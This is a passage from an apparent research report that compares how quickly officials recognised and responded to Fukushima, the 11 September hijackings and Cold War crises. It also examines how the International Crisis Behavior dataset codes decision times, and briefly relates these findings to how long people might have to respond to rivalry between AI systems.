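| 12 March, 18:25 | The zone widens to 20 km | 27 h 39 min |

TEPCO sent its first report within minutes of losing power. The government did not declare an emergency until 2 hours and 18 minutes after TEPCO's second report. The minister responsible for nuclear power took the matter to the prime minister, Naoto Kan, at about 17:40. Kan wanted to know more about the law and the state of the plant, and then left for a meeting with the leaders of the other parties before declaring the emergency.

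Meanwhile the plant's managers believed for hours that reactor 1's backup cooling device, which needed no pumps, was working. In fact its valves had closed when the power failed. The government inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2011) treated this misjudgement as a central problem. At 21:19 a gauge showed water covering the fuel, although later analysis indicates that the fuel was already melting. The people behind Kan's first evacuation order, four minutes later, therefore thought they were being cautious.

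Communication between the plant and the government was also poor. The emergency centre where officials were supposed to meet, about 5 km from the plant, had lost power and most of its communications. In Tokyo, ministers gathered on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office while the ministries' emergency team sat in the basement, where mobile phones did not work. Ministers got much of their information from TEPCO representatives who knew little, and Kan flew to the plant on the morning of 12 March partly to hear from its director.

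News reached residents as poorly as it reached officials. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own commission. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* found that only about a fifth of the people in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the 3 km order came. Most of those within 10 km learned of it from the 05:44 order.

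The inquiries mostly agreed on when events happened but not on who was to blame. The parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and accused the government, the regulators and TEPCO of collusion. It also criticised Kan's office for disrupting the chain of command by contacting the plant directly. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), gave more weight to poor preparation for a combined natural and nuclear disaster and to TEPCO's handling of the reactors. The IAEA's 2015 report pointed to a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable.

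The inquiries also differed on whether the earthquake had damaged vital equipment before the tsunami arrived. The parliamentary commission would not rule out such damage at reactor 1, while the other two inquiries found no sign that the earthquake had disabled the main safety systems. The disagreement affects blame because TEPCO had presented the tsunami as unforeseeable.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, also blamed Japanese culture, including its "reflexive obedience" and "reluctance to question authority" (quoted in Copeland Borough Council, 2012). Culture is a weak explanation for the delays, because Soviet officials were just as unwilling to act without orders, and so were senior managers in Washington on one occasion in 2001.

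### The four flights of 11 September 2001

Al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners over the eastern United States on the morning of 11 September 2001. Two agencies shared the defence of American airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled civilian flights, and NORAD, a joint American and Canadian military command, controlled the fighters. NORAD's north-eastern sector (NEADS) had four fighters on alert, two in Massachusetts and two at Langley in Virginia.

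The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, compared tapes, logs and radar records to establish when NEADS learned of each flight.

| Flight | Likely takeover | Air traffic control suspected a hijacking | NEADS heard | Crash | From takeover to notice | Notice before crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 08:14 | 08:25 | 08:38 | 08:46:40 | 24 min | 9 min |
| United 175 | 08:42–08:46 | 08:55 | 09:03 | 09:03:11 | 17–21 min | none |
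| American 77 | 08:51–08:54 | 09:21 | 09:34, as missing only | 09:37:46 | 40–43 min | none of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 09:28 | 09:32 | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | 39 min | none (4 min after the crash) |

In the commission's narrative, controllers first called NEADS about United 175 at 09:03, at about the moment it hit the second tower. The commission's summary table instead lists a call at 09:15, when controllers were telling NEADS which plane had hit the tower.

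Under the official procedure, a controller would tell a supervisor, whose managers would inform FAA headquarters. A coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for help. The centre would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defence, and the order would go down NORAD's chain of command. The procedure was designed for a hijacking in which the pilot signalled, the plane stayed visible and there was time to respond. It provided for an escort five miles behind the airliner, but not for an interception.

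The Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) got nine minutes' notice of American 11 only because air traffic controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and telephoned the military themselves. The NEADS commander asked his general for permission to launch fighters, and the general told him to go ahead, saying "we'll get authorities later". The fighters were still on the ground when the plane hit the World Trade Center. Staff at NEADS did not know where to send them, because the hijackers had switched off the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft on radar.

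American 77 vanished from its controller's screen at 08:56. FAA radar was still tracking the plane, but for just over eight minutes the software did not display it to the controllers in Indianapolis. They did not know about the other hijackings, so they assumed the plane had crashed, and they searched to the west while it flew east. NEADS learned that the plane was missing only because its staff rang the FAA's Washington centre about another aircraft.

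At 09:21 an FAA official passed on a false report that American 11, which had already crashed, was still flying and was heading for Washington. NEADS launched the Langley fighters to intercept it, but an incomplete order and a standard flight plan sent them out over the ocean. The fighters were about 150 miles away when American 77 struck the Pentagon.

FAA headquarters had fewer excuses over United 93. Managers there knew of the hijacking from 09:34, but nobody at headquarters ever asked the military for help with that flight. At about 09:36, controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's national command centre whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to ring a nearby base. The command centre replied that people higher up had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, the command centre raised the question again with headquarters, where an official answered, "Oh, God, I don't know", and added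 that everybody had just left the room.

The passengers of United 93 responded faster than the agencies. They learned about the attacks in New York through phone calls to people on the ground, and according to one call they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. Their assault began at 09:57, 29 minutes after the takeover, and the plane crashed in Pennsylvania six minutes later. They had accurate information, did not need anyone's permission and had no doubt about what would happen if they waited.

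### Permission to shoot

Before that morning, officials understood that only the president or the secretary of defence could order fighters to shoot down an airliner. The table shows how the permission passed down the chain of command, with times measured from the first takeover, at 08:14.

| Time | Step | Time since the first takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Cheney, in a White House shelter, authorises fighters to engage | 1 h 56 min to 2 h 1 min |
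| 10:18 | Cheney rings President Bush, who confirms | 2 h 4 min |
| 10:31 | NEADS receives the authorisation by instant message | 2 h 17 min |
| 10:42 | Fighters start to take off from Andrews air base with freedom to fire | 2 h 28 min |
| Never | Langley pilots receive the authorisation | – |

Cheney said that when he authorised fighters to attack, he was relying on an earlier call in which Bush had approved the idea. Bush also remembered such a call. The 9/11 Commission found no written record of it, but noted that the records were incomplete. The first plane Cheney authorised the fighters to attack, United 93, had already crashed. The Secret Service had probably been following its projected course on an FAA display.

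The commanders at NEADS did not pass on the instruction to shoot down aircraft, because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The Langley pilots over Washington had orders only to identify aircraft. Nobody had told them that the threat came from airliners, and their leader at first suspected a Russian missile. At 10:39 Cheney wrongly told the secretary of defence, Donald Rumsfeld, that pilots had received the instruction and had already shot down "a couple of aircraft".

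The Andrews pilots received permission to fire through a different route. A Secret Service agent on two telephones relayed instructions from the White House to their general. Bush and Cheney told the commission they had not known these fighters were in the air.

NORAD officials testified in 2003 that NEADS had heard about United 93 at 09:16 and American 77 at 09:24, which would have given the military 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 to respond to American 77. The tapes showed that both times were wrong, and at 09:16 the hijackers had not yet taken over United 93. The officials also maintained that fighters would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not, but the commission doubted it. It estimated that the plane would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23, 6 to 16 minutes after NEADS heard of it, and permission to fire did not reach NEADS until 10:31.

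### Why the reports were late or wrong

Somebody nearby usually knew more than the people in charge, so missing data caused less of the delay than it might seem. Aleksandr Akimov led the night shift at Chernobyl's reactor 4, and a colleague wrote that he declared an accident of the gravest category at 03:40, more than an hour before the call to Gorbachev. In other accounts, Akimov insisted that the reactor was intact. On 11 September, the FAA's Boston and New York centres, its Washington headquarters and the military each had part of the information. False data did more damage, because the Chernobyl director's reassuring report, the faulty water gauge at Fukushima and the false report that American 11 was still flying each led officials to stop looking or to look in the wrong place.

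Reluctance to report bad news mattered most at Chernobyl, where an official who raised the alarm risked being blamed for the accident and for any panic. Such reluctance played little part on 11 September. The controller handling American 11 told his supervisor as soon as he understood that he was listening to a hijacker, but the news took another 13 minutes to reach the military.

On the morning of 11 September, the failure was in communication between organisations. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 09:30, but before 10:00 none of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the military. Operators had trouble finding secure telephone numbers, so an FAA representative joined the Pentagon's call only at 10:17, and he was not responsible for hijackings and had no access to anyone who was. An honest report can move up quickly within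 one organisation and still never reach another that needs it. This would be a serious weakness if the evidence of AI rivalry were spread among several companies and governments.

Unclear authority is the plainest cause of delay in all three cases. Bryukhanov told a colleague that he had no right to order an evacuation. The Cleveland controllers could have telephoned an air base but waited for approval. The response was much quicker where people acted without asking. Fukushima Prefecture ordered its own evacuation 33 minutes before the prime minister did. Soon after learning that a plane had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the operations manager at the FAA's command centre, ordered every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 landed safely.

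Those decisions were good, but they were also safe, since an unnecessary landing or a night away from home does little harm. At about 10:30 that morning, people in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot it down. The aircraft was actually a medical helicopter. Its crew may have survived because the chain of command, which had also been too slow to stop the hijackers, did not get the order to any pilot in time.

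## Decisions by crisis groups in Cold War confrontations

On 11 September most of the delay came before anyone with authority understood what was happening. In four earlier confrontations, senior American officials had the news and had to choose a response. The confrontations were North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, a Soviet threat to send troops to Egypt in 1973, and Cambodia's seizure of the merchant ship Mayaguez in 1975. The officials' decisions, timed from declassified minutes, logs and tape recordings, took between two hours and a little over four days.

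### How a crisis group works

When a crisis is too urgent or too secret for a full cabinet, a head of government usually handles it with a small group of senior officials, known as a crisis group. Most members are included because they control something the government may need, such as ships, spies or embassies, and a few because the leader trusts their judgement. Some groups exist for only one crisis, as in the Korean crisis of 1950 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Nixon administration had a permanent one, the Washington Special Actions Group, which a staff member could summon by telephone.

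Minutes of the Washington Special Actions Group (1973) show an ordinary first meeting. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at 8:00 Washington time on 6 October 1973, and at 9:01 a dozen people from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA met in the Situation Room. The meeting lasted 65 minutes and ended with the Pentagon assigned to list the naval forces within reach and how long they would need to arrive, and the CIA assigned to write an estimate. Quandt (2023), who was there as a White House official, recalls that the group met almost every day that month.

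Between meetings, officials turn the discussion into written options. The State Department's *October 1962*, a list of papers from the Cuban crisis, includes one plan for a single limited air strike and another for a blockade, either of which the president could have approved. In the American system the group only advises and the president decides, as was true in three of the four cases.

### Korea, 24 to 30 June 1950

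According to the army history in Korean War Online's *The Communist Challenge*, North Korea attacked at 4:00 on 25 June 1950, which was 15:00 on Saturday 24 June in Washington. President Harry Truman was at home in Missouri. The political scientist Glenn Paige reconstructed the following week in *The Korean decision, June 24-30, 1950* (1968), using documents and interviews with the people involved.

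| Washington time | Event | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June, 21:26 | The ambassador's cable reaches the State Department | about 6.5 hours |
| 24 June, about 23:20 | Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, telephones Truman | about 8 hours |
| 25 June, evening | Truman meets his advisers at Blair House, his temporary residence | about 29 hours |
| 26 June, 21:00 | The group meets again, and Truman sends air and naval forces to support the South | 2 days 6 hours |
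| 30 June, about 05:00 | Truman approves one regiment of ground troops | 5 days 14 hours |
| 30 June, mid-morning | Truman approves a much larger ground force | about 5 days 19 hours |

Truman committed the United States to the Korean War in steps, slightly larger each time, and each took a single meeting or less. At the second Blair House meeting, he sent the navy into the war. The State Department's record, *Korean Situation* (1950), lists twelve advisers and notes that the navy secretary arrived just after the meeting adjourned. Truman approved sending the first ground troops into battle with even less discussion. The army secretary telephoned him before dawn on 30 June, and he agreed at once without calling the group together. The first American soldiers went into action five days later.

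Truman later described the choice as a simple one between "resistance or capitulation", a phrase Matray (2021) quotes from his memoirs, and he had the appeasement of the 1930s in mind. In practice he found several intermediate options, such as shipping weapons, and he held back ground troops for five days. But the discussion was about how much force would stop North Korea, and hardly at all about whether to resist. The UN Security Council had already condemned the attack by the second meeting.

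Recorded times from that week need some care. State Department editors found one telegram dated 25 June whose drafter remembered taking it to the code room around midnight and thought it went out at about 1:00 on the 26th.

### Cuba: from the photographs to the blockade

An American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in western Cuba on the morning of Sunday 14 October 1962, and analysts recognised them the next afternoon. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, heard that evening but decided to let President John F. Kennedy sleep, so Kennedy learned of the missiles at about 8:45 a.m. on Tuesday 16 October, two days after the flight. Recognition might have come earlier. John McCone, the head of the CIA, claimed in his *Memorandum for Discussion* (1962) to have predicted such missiles in at least a dozen reports since early August.

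Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings that followed. The table below draws on those recordings and on notes of the meetings he did not tape or attend.

| Hours since Kennedy heard | Date | State of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 October, late morning | Kennedy expects to attack the missiles |
| 10 | 16 October, evening | Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggests a blockade, but most still expect an attack |
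| 50 | 18 October, late morning | New photographs show sites for longer-range missiles, and the military chiefs want an invasion |
| 63 | 18 October, around midnight | Kennedy notes that opinion has moved to a blockade |
| 74 | 19 October, late morning | Bundy and several others argue for an air strike again |
| about 104 | 20 October, late afternoon | Kennedy chooses the blockade |

On the first morning of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and his advisers argued over the size of the attack. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* describes a proposal to hit all the missiles, aircraft and nuclear stores as fast as possible and to be ready to invade within seven days. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the military chiefs, mentioned a naval blockade, but only as an addition to the air attack. According to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on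 16 October 1962*, Pentagon officials left to study a quick strike, and State Department officials to study how to act without losing allies. Kennedy kept to his announced schedule, including a formal lunch, so that outsiders would not notice the crisis.

That evening McNamara described a middle course between diplomacy and attack, a blockade in which the navy would stop further weapons from reaching Cuba while aircraft watched the island. Its great weakness was that it would leave the missiles already there in place, giving the Soviets time to finish them. But an air strike would probably miss some of the missiles and kill Soviet soldiers, which might lead Moscow to retaliate, perhaps against West Berlin. Some advisers, including Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The president could still order a strike if the blockade failed,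 but he could not undo one.

After the discussions of 18 October, Kennedy dictated a summary alone in the Oval Office, which Naftali and Zelikow (2001) published in *The Presidential Recordings*. He said that opinions had "obviously switched" during the day from a first strike to a blockade. Opinions partly switched back at the next day's meeting, which Kennedy did not attend. Eighteen people were there, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Bundy told them that he had slept badly and now preferred an air strike, and Acheson, by then a private citizen, agreed. The group split in two so that each camp could write out its plan and criticise the other's. Kennedy heard both cases on the 20th and chose the blockade. The next day the general who would have commanded the strike told him that he could not promise to destroy every missile.

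Kennedy announced the blockade on television at 19:00 on 22 October, calling it a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. It took effect at 10:00 on 24 October. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 24* (1962) shows that America's nuclear bombers were due to go to DEFCON 2 at the same time. DEFCON is a scale of military readiness from 5 (normal peacetime) to 1 (imminent nuclear war). On 28 October, twelve days after Kennedy first heard of the missiles, Moscow agreed to remove them.

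In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had almost a week to choose and prepare his response because neither the press nor Moscow knew he had learned of the missiles. People deciding how to respond to rival AI systems might not have as long to deliberate in secret, since the systems might be able to read their messages.

### Would a shorter deadline have meant an attack?

President Kennedy told television interviewers in December 1962 that if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours of the Cuban missile crisis, he would probably not have chosen as prudently. Robert Kennedy wrote much the same in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought that even a decision within 48 hours would have been the wrong one.

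The tapes of the first day partly support them. In the JFK Library's transcript of the morning meeting, President Kennedy says that "we're going to take out these missiles" and leaves open only whether to attack other targets as well. In the library's transcript of the evening meeting, Robert Kennedy wonders aloud whether the United States could find or stage a pretext for invading, which is some way from the position he describes in his memoir. If even he was considering an invasion, a vote that night would probably have favoured force.

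During the Cuban missile crisis, there wasn't going to be a vote, and Kennedy knew he had some days to decide. People often talk more boldly about a decision they don't have to make yet. The attack wasn't ready either. Kennedy leaned towards a narrow strike on the missiles alone, but his military chiefs strongly opposed it and wanted a much larger attack, which worried him. With a 24-hour deadline, he would have had to overrule them, accept a plan he distrusted, or choose something milder. McNamara had given him a milder option within ten hours.

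A deadline's effect would also have depended on when it fell. A deadline at 63 hours would have produced a blockade, but at 74 hours the group was divided, with several members arguing for an attack they had seemed to give up the night before. Opinion moved towards the blockade over the week, but not steadily, so more time did not always make the group more cautious.

Kennedy did face a short deadline later. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The group had agreed a few days earlier that the air force would respond to such an attack by destroying the missile site responsible, but Kennedy held the air force back. The same evening he sent his brother to the Soviet ambassador with a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. He made both decisions within hours, and both were cautious. But by then he had been thinking about little else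 for eleven days, so this is better evidence of how a leader acts under pressure at the end of a long deliberation than at the start of one.

The participants' claim that they would have attacked Cuba if they had been rushed is likely at best, and only for a deadline of about a day. An attack would certainly have been riskier than they knew. The Soviet force there numbered about 42,000, several times the American estimate, and it had short-range nuclear weapons that American intelligence had not identified as nuclear.

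### The Kremlin's pace

The Soviet leaders' small group was the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. Vladimir Malin, a senior Party official, took outline notes of its meetings. Its members met late on 22 October, Moscow time, knowing that Kennedy was about to speak but not what he would say. They were still at work when he spoke at 2:00 a.m., and within hours they had ordered several ships bound for Cuba to turn back. On 25 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his colleagues that he was ready to remove the missiles from Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. They settled on final terms on 28 October, five and a half days after the speech.

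The two governments therefore decided at a similar speed, but they learned of each other's decisions much more slowly. American officials at a staff meeting on the morning of 24 October expected the navy to intercept a Soviet freighter, the Kimovsk, that afternoon, but the ship had turned round the day before. On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter offering the outline of a settlement. The American embassy in Moscow received it at about 16:45 local time, and the last part reached the State Department some eleven to twelve hours later, after the letter had been translated, encoded and sent in sections. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent his coded telegrams to Moscow by handing them to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

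During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy another letter, asking for more, before Kennedy had answered the previous one. The Soviet government broadcast the new letter on the radio. It also broadcast the final acceptance on 28 October, to avoid the delay of sending it by cable. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline.

### The alert of 24 October 1973

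By late October 1973 Israel had recovered from the surprise attack and was encircling an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. On the evening of the 24th Dobrynin telephoned Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, and read him a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that otherwise Moscow might have to consider acting alone.

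The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a Pentagon history, puts the call at 21:35, while Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, puts it just before 22:00. Seven officials met in the Situation Room at about 22:40. At 23:41, about two hours after the call and one hour after the meeting began, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. Shortly after midnight the group also sent aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean and alerted an airborne division.

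None of the seven held elected office. President Richard Nixon, worn down by the Watergate scandal, was asleep. Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake him, and Haig said no. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, later remembered Haig occasionally leaving the meeting and returning with Nixon's answers. The Pentagon's historians suspect that either Haig was only pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered. Two days later, Nixon told reporters that he had ordered the alert himself shortly after midnight, but Moorer had already sent the order by then. The Nixon Foundation (2014) repeats the claim that Nixon raised the alert, and dates it to 25 October.

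The group misread Moscow in several ways. Kissinger thought that the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness, but the Kremlin barely understood Watergate. He and his colleagues took a pause in the Soviet airlift to Egypt as a sign that the planes were about to carry troops. Moscow had no serious plan to intervene, and Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff. Quandt thought at the time that it was a bluff. Kissinger later argued that he could not take the chance, which is fair if an alert does little harm. This one did little harm because Brezhnev chose to ignore it, against the advice of colleagues who wanted to mobilise.

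The same officials had taken a week to decide to fly weapons to Israel in American military aircraft. Israel asked urgently for weapons on the evening of 6 October, and Washington made the decision on the morning of the 13th. Schlesinger and Kissinger at first expected Israel to win quickly, and Kissinger then wanted to keep American help out of sight. The air force had begun planning on 7 October without waiting for instructions. Its first aircraft left at 19:43 on the day of the decision, after Portugal had agreed to let it refuel in the Azores and the wind there had dropped. Neither the alert nor the airlift alone shows how quickly this group generally made decisions.

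### The Mayaguez, 12 to 15 May 1975

Cambodian forces seized the Mayaguez and its crew of 40 at about 3:00 Washington time on 12 May 1975. President Gerald Ford was annoyed by how late he heard of it and asked for a review. Kissinger's *Evaluation of the Performance of Our National Security Mechanism* goes through the response step by step and is fairly frank, although he largely ran the system he was judging.

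| Washington time | Event | Time since the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, soon after 05:00 | First report reaches Washington | over 2 hours |
| 12 May, 08:00 | Kissinger hears | 5 hours |
| 12 May, 12:00 | The National Security Council meets | 9 hours |
| 12 May, 21:16 | Aircraft definitely locate the ship | 18 hours |
| 13 May, around midnight | Ford approves an armed assault in principle | about 45 hours |
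| 14 May, 17:14 | The first marines take off from Thailand | 2 days 14 hours |
| 14 May, 20:45 | An American warship comes alongside the Mayaguez and finds nobody aboard | 2 days 18 hours |

The meeting times come from Head, Short and McFarlane, and the times of the recovery come from a log in the Ford Library. Duty officers in Washington spent the first three hours waiting for more information, because they had only an unconfirmed report and knew that urgent messages of that kind often prove wrong. Once the officials met, William Colby, the director of the CIA, and Schlesinger told Ford that the ship would soon be in the port of Kompong Som. The evidence was thin, and Kissinger wrote that somewhere along the way it had turned into "a pretense of hard fact". The ship never went there, but because everyone thought it already had, the council did not immediately consider how to keep it where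 it was.

Head and colleagues report that timing became the main question after the midnight meeting, and that Kissinger wanted to attack as early as possible, before the Cambodians could take the crew to the mainland. The crew reached the mainland by fishing boat at about the time of that meeting. The Cambodians then moved them to another island and released them at about the time the marines landed on Koh Tang, which the crew had left more than a day earlier. Forty-one American servicemen died, 23 of them in a helicopter crash in Thailand before the operation began.

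Ford suspended the bombing of Kompong Som at about 20:25 on 14 May, and by 20:31 Washington had confirmation that the strikes had stopped, even though the order had been passed on five times. Information passed less well between offices in Washington, and Kissinger complained of "great difficulty in sending it a few blocks". On 13 May the State Department did not know that the navy and air force had permission to sink Cambodian gunboats. Agencies also had trouble sharing information on 11 September 2001.

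Written records can make a response look slower than it was. On the morning of 13 May, Ford told the military to stop all boats leaving Koh Tang, and that evening he asked why the message had gone out only at 15:30. Officers had telephoned the order at once and sent the written copy later for the files.

### Does a short deadline make decisions worse?

The next table starts the clock when the official who could call the group together heard the news.

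| Case | Until the group met | Until the main order |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | about 20 hours | about 2 days (air and naval forces) |
| Cuba, 1962 | 3 hours | a little over 4 days (blockade) |
| Alert, 1973 | about 1 hour | about 2 hours |
| Mayaguez, 1975 | 4 hours | about 2 days 9 hours (assault) |

Political scientists began to study time pressure systematically in the 1960s. Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation with a threat to important goals, little time to decide, and surprise. He had people play the leaders of invented countries to see how these features changed their behaviour, and the results were mixed. Ole Holsti studied the documents that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War. As the stress rose, they wrote more about the lack of time and increasingly felt that they had no options while their opponents still had many. He contrasted them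 with Kennedy's group, which worked to gain time for itself and for Khrushchev.

Michael Brecher disputed two parts of Hermann's definition, arguing that a crisis need not come as a surprise and that the time to respond need only be limited, not short. He studied the Israeli cabinet in 1967 and 1973 and found that heavy stress did not regularly stop ministers from looking for information and options. His findings and Holsti's may be compatible, since people under pressure can feel that their choices are narrowing while they keep searching for new ones.

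The four American cases only loosely fit a trade-off between speed and quality. The longest deliberation, over Cuba, has the best reputation, and the shortest was based on a misreading of Moscow. But planners had more than two days for the Mayaguez and still did not know where the crew was. Extra time helped Kennedy because new photographs and arguments kept coming in and his advisers were free to change their minds. In the Mayaguez case, much of the time was spent moving forces into position for a plan that nobody was seriously questioning.

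Judging decisions by their results is also unreliable. The 1973 alert ended well partly because Brezhnev was patient, and if one Soviet officer had fired a nuclear weapon in Cuba, historians would describe Kennedy's week of discussion very differently. A safer test is whether a group considered several options, checked its main assumptions and heard objections. By that test, Cuba still comes out best, the alert does poorly, and Korea falls in between.

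The Cuban missile crisis has also had more attention than the other cases. Miller (2019), in *The Mayaguez Incident*, points out that military colleges teach it as standard material, and argues that officers would learn more from the Mayaguez. Four American cases, most of them famous, are too few to settle how much a short deadline usually harms decisions. Brecher later worked with other researchers to code hundreds of crises from many countries.

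## Datasets on decision time in crises between states

Brecher ran the International Crisis Behavior Project (ICB) for decades with the political scientist Jonathan Wilkenfeld. Version 16, the latest edition of its dataset, covers 1918 to 2021 and contains 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors, which are states whose leaders were themselves in crisis. Researchers write a short history of each crisis and code it into variables, including the dates on which leaders noticed a threat and responded to it. Iakhnis and James (2019) explain in *Near crises in world politics* that the series starts after the First World War because the project depends on knowing what leaders perceived, which is much easier to study from then on.

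A state counts as a crisis actor when its highest leaders simultaneously perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of being drawn into fighting. As Brecher argued against Hermann, the time need not be short. Response time is measured separately for each actor. The Cuban crisis of 1962 is one entry in the list of international crises but three in the list of actors, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba entered it separately.

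### The variables that measure time

*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003), the codebook for version 4, lists six variables relevant to decision speed.

| Variable | What the coders enter |
|---|---|
| TRIGDATE | The date on which leaders perceived the event that set off their crisis |
| RESPDATE | The date on which they formulated their major response |
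| TRGRESRA | The number of days from the first date to the second, counting the day of the trigger as day 1 |
| TRGTERRA | The number of days from perceiving the trigger to the end of the crisis |
| SIZEDU | How many political leaders shaped the response: 1 to 4, 5 to 10, or more than 10 |
| STRCDU | Whether they acted through an existing body such as a cabinet, a special crisis unit, or a mixture of the two |

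TRGRESRA is the most relevant variable here. It measures the time from when leaders learn of the crisis to when they choose a response, so it corresponds closely to the decision stage. It excludes recognition entirely and usually excludes implementation.

The accuracy of the dates depends on the historical sources. Coders look for the trigger date in leaders' diaries, memoirs and speeches. If they can't find the day, they enter only the month and year and estimate the number of days as closely as they can. If they don't know when leaders formulated a response, they use the date the state carried it out. This rule probably makes poorly documented governments look slower than well documented ones, because their recorded response times are more likely to include some implementation time.

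The codebook's example of a response date is 23 January 1963, for a massive Chinese attack on India, but the two countries fought their border war in October and November 1962. The mistake may be confined to the example, but it is a reason to check any single coded date before relying on it.

### Coding the Cuban missile crisis by hand

Each number takes considerable judgement, as the American side of the Cuban crisis shows. The codes below apply the 2003 rules to the dates already established from Kennedy's tapes and the minutes.

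| Item | Evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Type of trigger | An intelligence report on the missiles | 4 (external change) |
| TRIGDATE | Kennedy hears of them on 16 October | 19621016 |
| Major response | A naval blockade | 6 (non-violent military act) |
| RESPDATE | Kennedy chooses the blockade on 20 October | 19621020 |
| TRGRESRA | 16 October is day 1 | 5 |
| SIZEDU | Kennedy and a few others, or the wider group | 1 (small) or 2 (medium) |
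| STRCDU | A group formed for this crisis | 2 (ad hoc) |
| TRGTERRA | Moscow agrees on 28 October to remove the missiles | 13 |

The size of the group is the hardest value to determine. Brecher and Wilkenfeld count only political leaders, not officials, military officers or advisers, which excludes most of the 18 people at the meeting of 19 October. It is unclear whether a cabinet secretary such as McNamara counts as a political leader or an adviser. The end date is also debatable. Kennedy did not lift the blockade until 20 November, and a coder who thought he feared war until then would enter 36 days instead of 13.

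The figure of 5 days depends on good records. If historians knew only that the blockade took effect on 24 October, the response time under the rules would be 9 days. The Soviet response time depends on which response coders count. Kennedy's speech was on 23 October in Moscow, so the response time would be 1 day if they chose the order to turn ships back and 6 days if they chose the final terms of 28 October. Under the rules, coders must choose the most important response, and historians could reasonably disagree about which it was.

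The International Crisis Behavior Project's own coders may have decided some of these points differently. Readers can look up selected official values for a crisis starting from the project's *Welcome to the ICB Data Viewer*.

Whole days are also a coarse unit. Kennedy took about 104 hours, or a little over four days, but the code is 5 because the first day counts as 1. A code of 1 means that less than 24 hours passed. For any higher code *n*, the true interval lies somewhere between

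24 × (*n* − 2) and 24 × *n* hours

so a 5 can stand for anything from just over three days to just under five, and a 2 for anything from a few minutes to almost two days. In October 1973, Washington raised its military alert about two hours after receiving the Soviet threat, all on one evening, which gives a code of 1. If the Soviet ambassador had telephoned two hours later, the same two-hour decision would have run past midnight and scored 2.

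Whether this matters depends on how long AI rivalry would give people to act. If they had a month, the codes would be precise enough to show which governments had decided within that time. If they had six hours, even a code of 1 would not show whether a government had decided in time.

### What the published figures cover

The codebook's entry for TRGRESRA gives no average or measure of spread. *Back to the Brink* (Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten, 2016), the most accessible analysis of the data, reports figures for a longer interval, from the start of a crisis to its end. It covers 455 crises from 1918 to 2007. About half lasted less than 82 days, but the average was 161 days because 11 per cent lasted more than a year and some more than two.

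These durations put an upper limit on response times, but the limit is too high to show how fast leaders usually decide. A state's major response normally comes before its crisis ends, so in about half of the crises the leaders must have responded within 82 days. In the Cuban case, the same reasoning would show only that Kennedy responded within 13 days, when he took about four.

Crises that escalated to war lasted 229 days on average, about 100 days longer than those with little or no violence. Fighting itself lengthens a crisis, so this difference does not show that slow decisions lead to war.

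*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) codes three steps in each of 300 crises from 1963 to 2019: the act that set off the crisis, the reply, and the first state's answer to the reply. It finds that states are more likely to match each other's escalation or restraint when the stakes are low. The data record whether each step was violent, not how long it took. But the paper gives a theoretical reason to think that speed matters. A quick resort to violence may convince an opponent of a state's strength while making the state's promises of restraint harder to believe. Leaders who see this may delay on purpose.

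*International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* tested for differences between types of government using 895 cases from the project. Democracies and other states behaved alike in many ways in the first stages of a crisis, apparently because the shock of the trigger pushed them in the same direction, and they diverged only over the crisis as a whole. This hints that democracies may not be much slower to make their first response, even though their leaders have more people to consult. However, the finding is about kinds of behaviour and does not show how many days either group took to respond.

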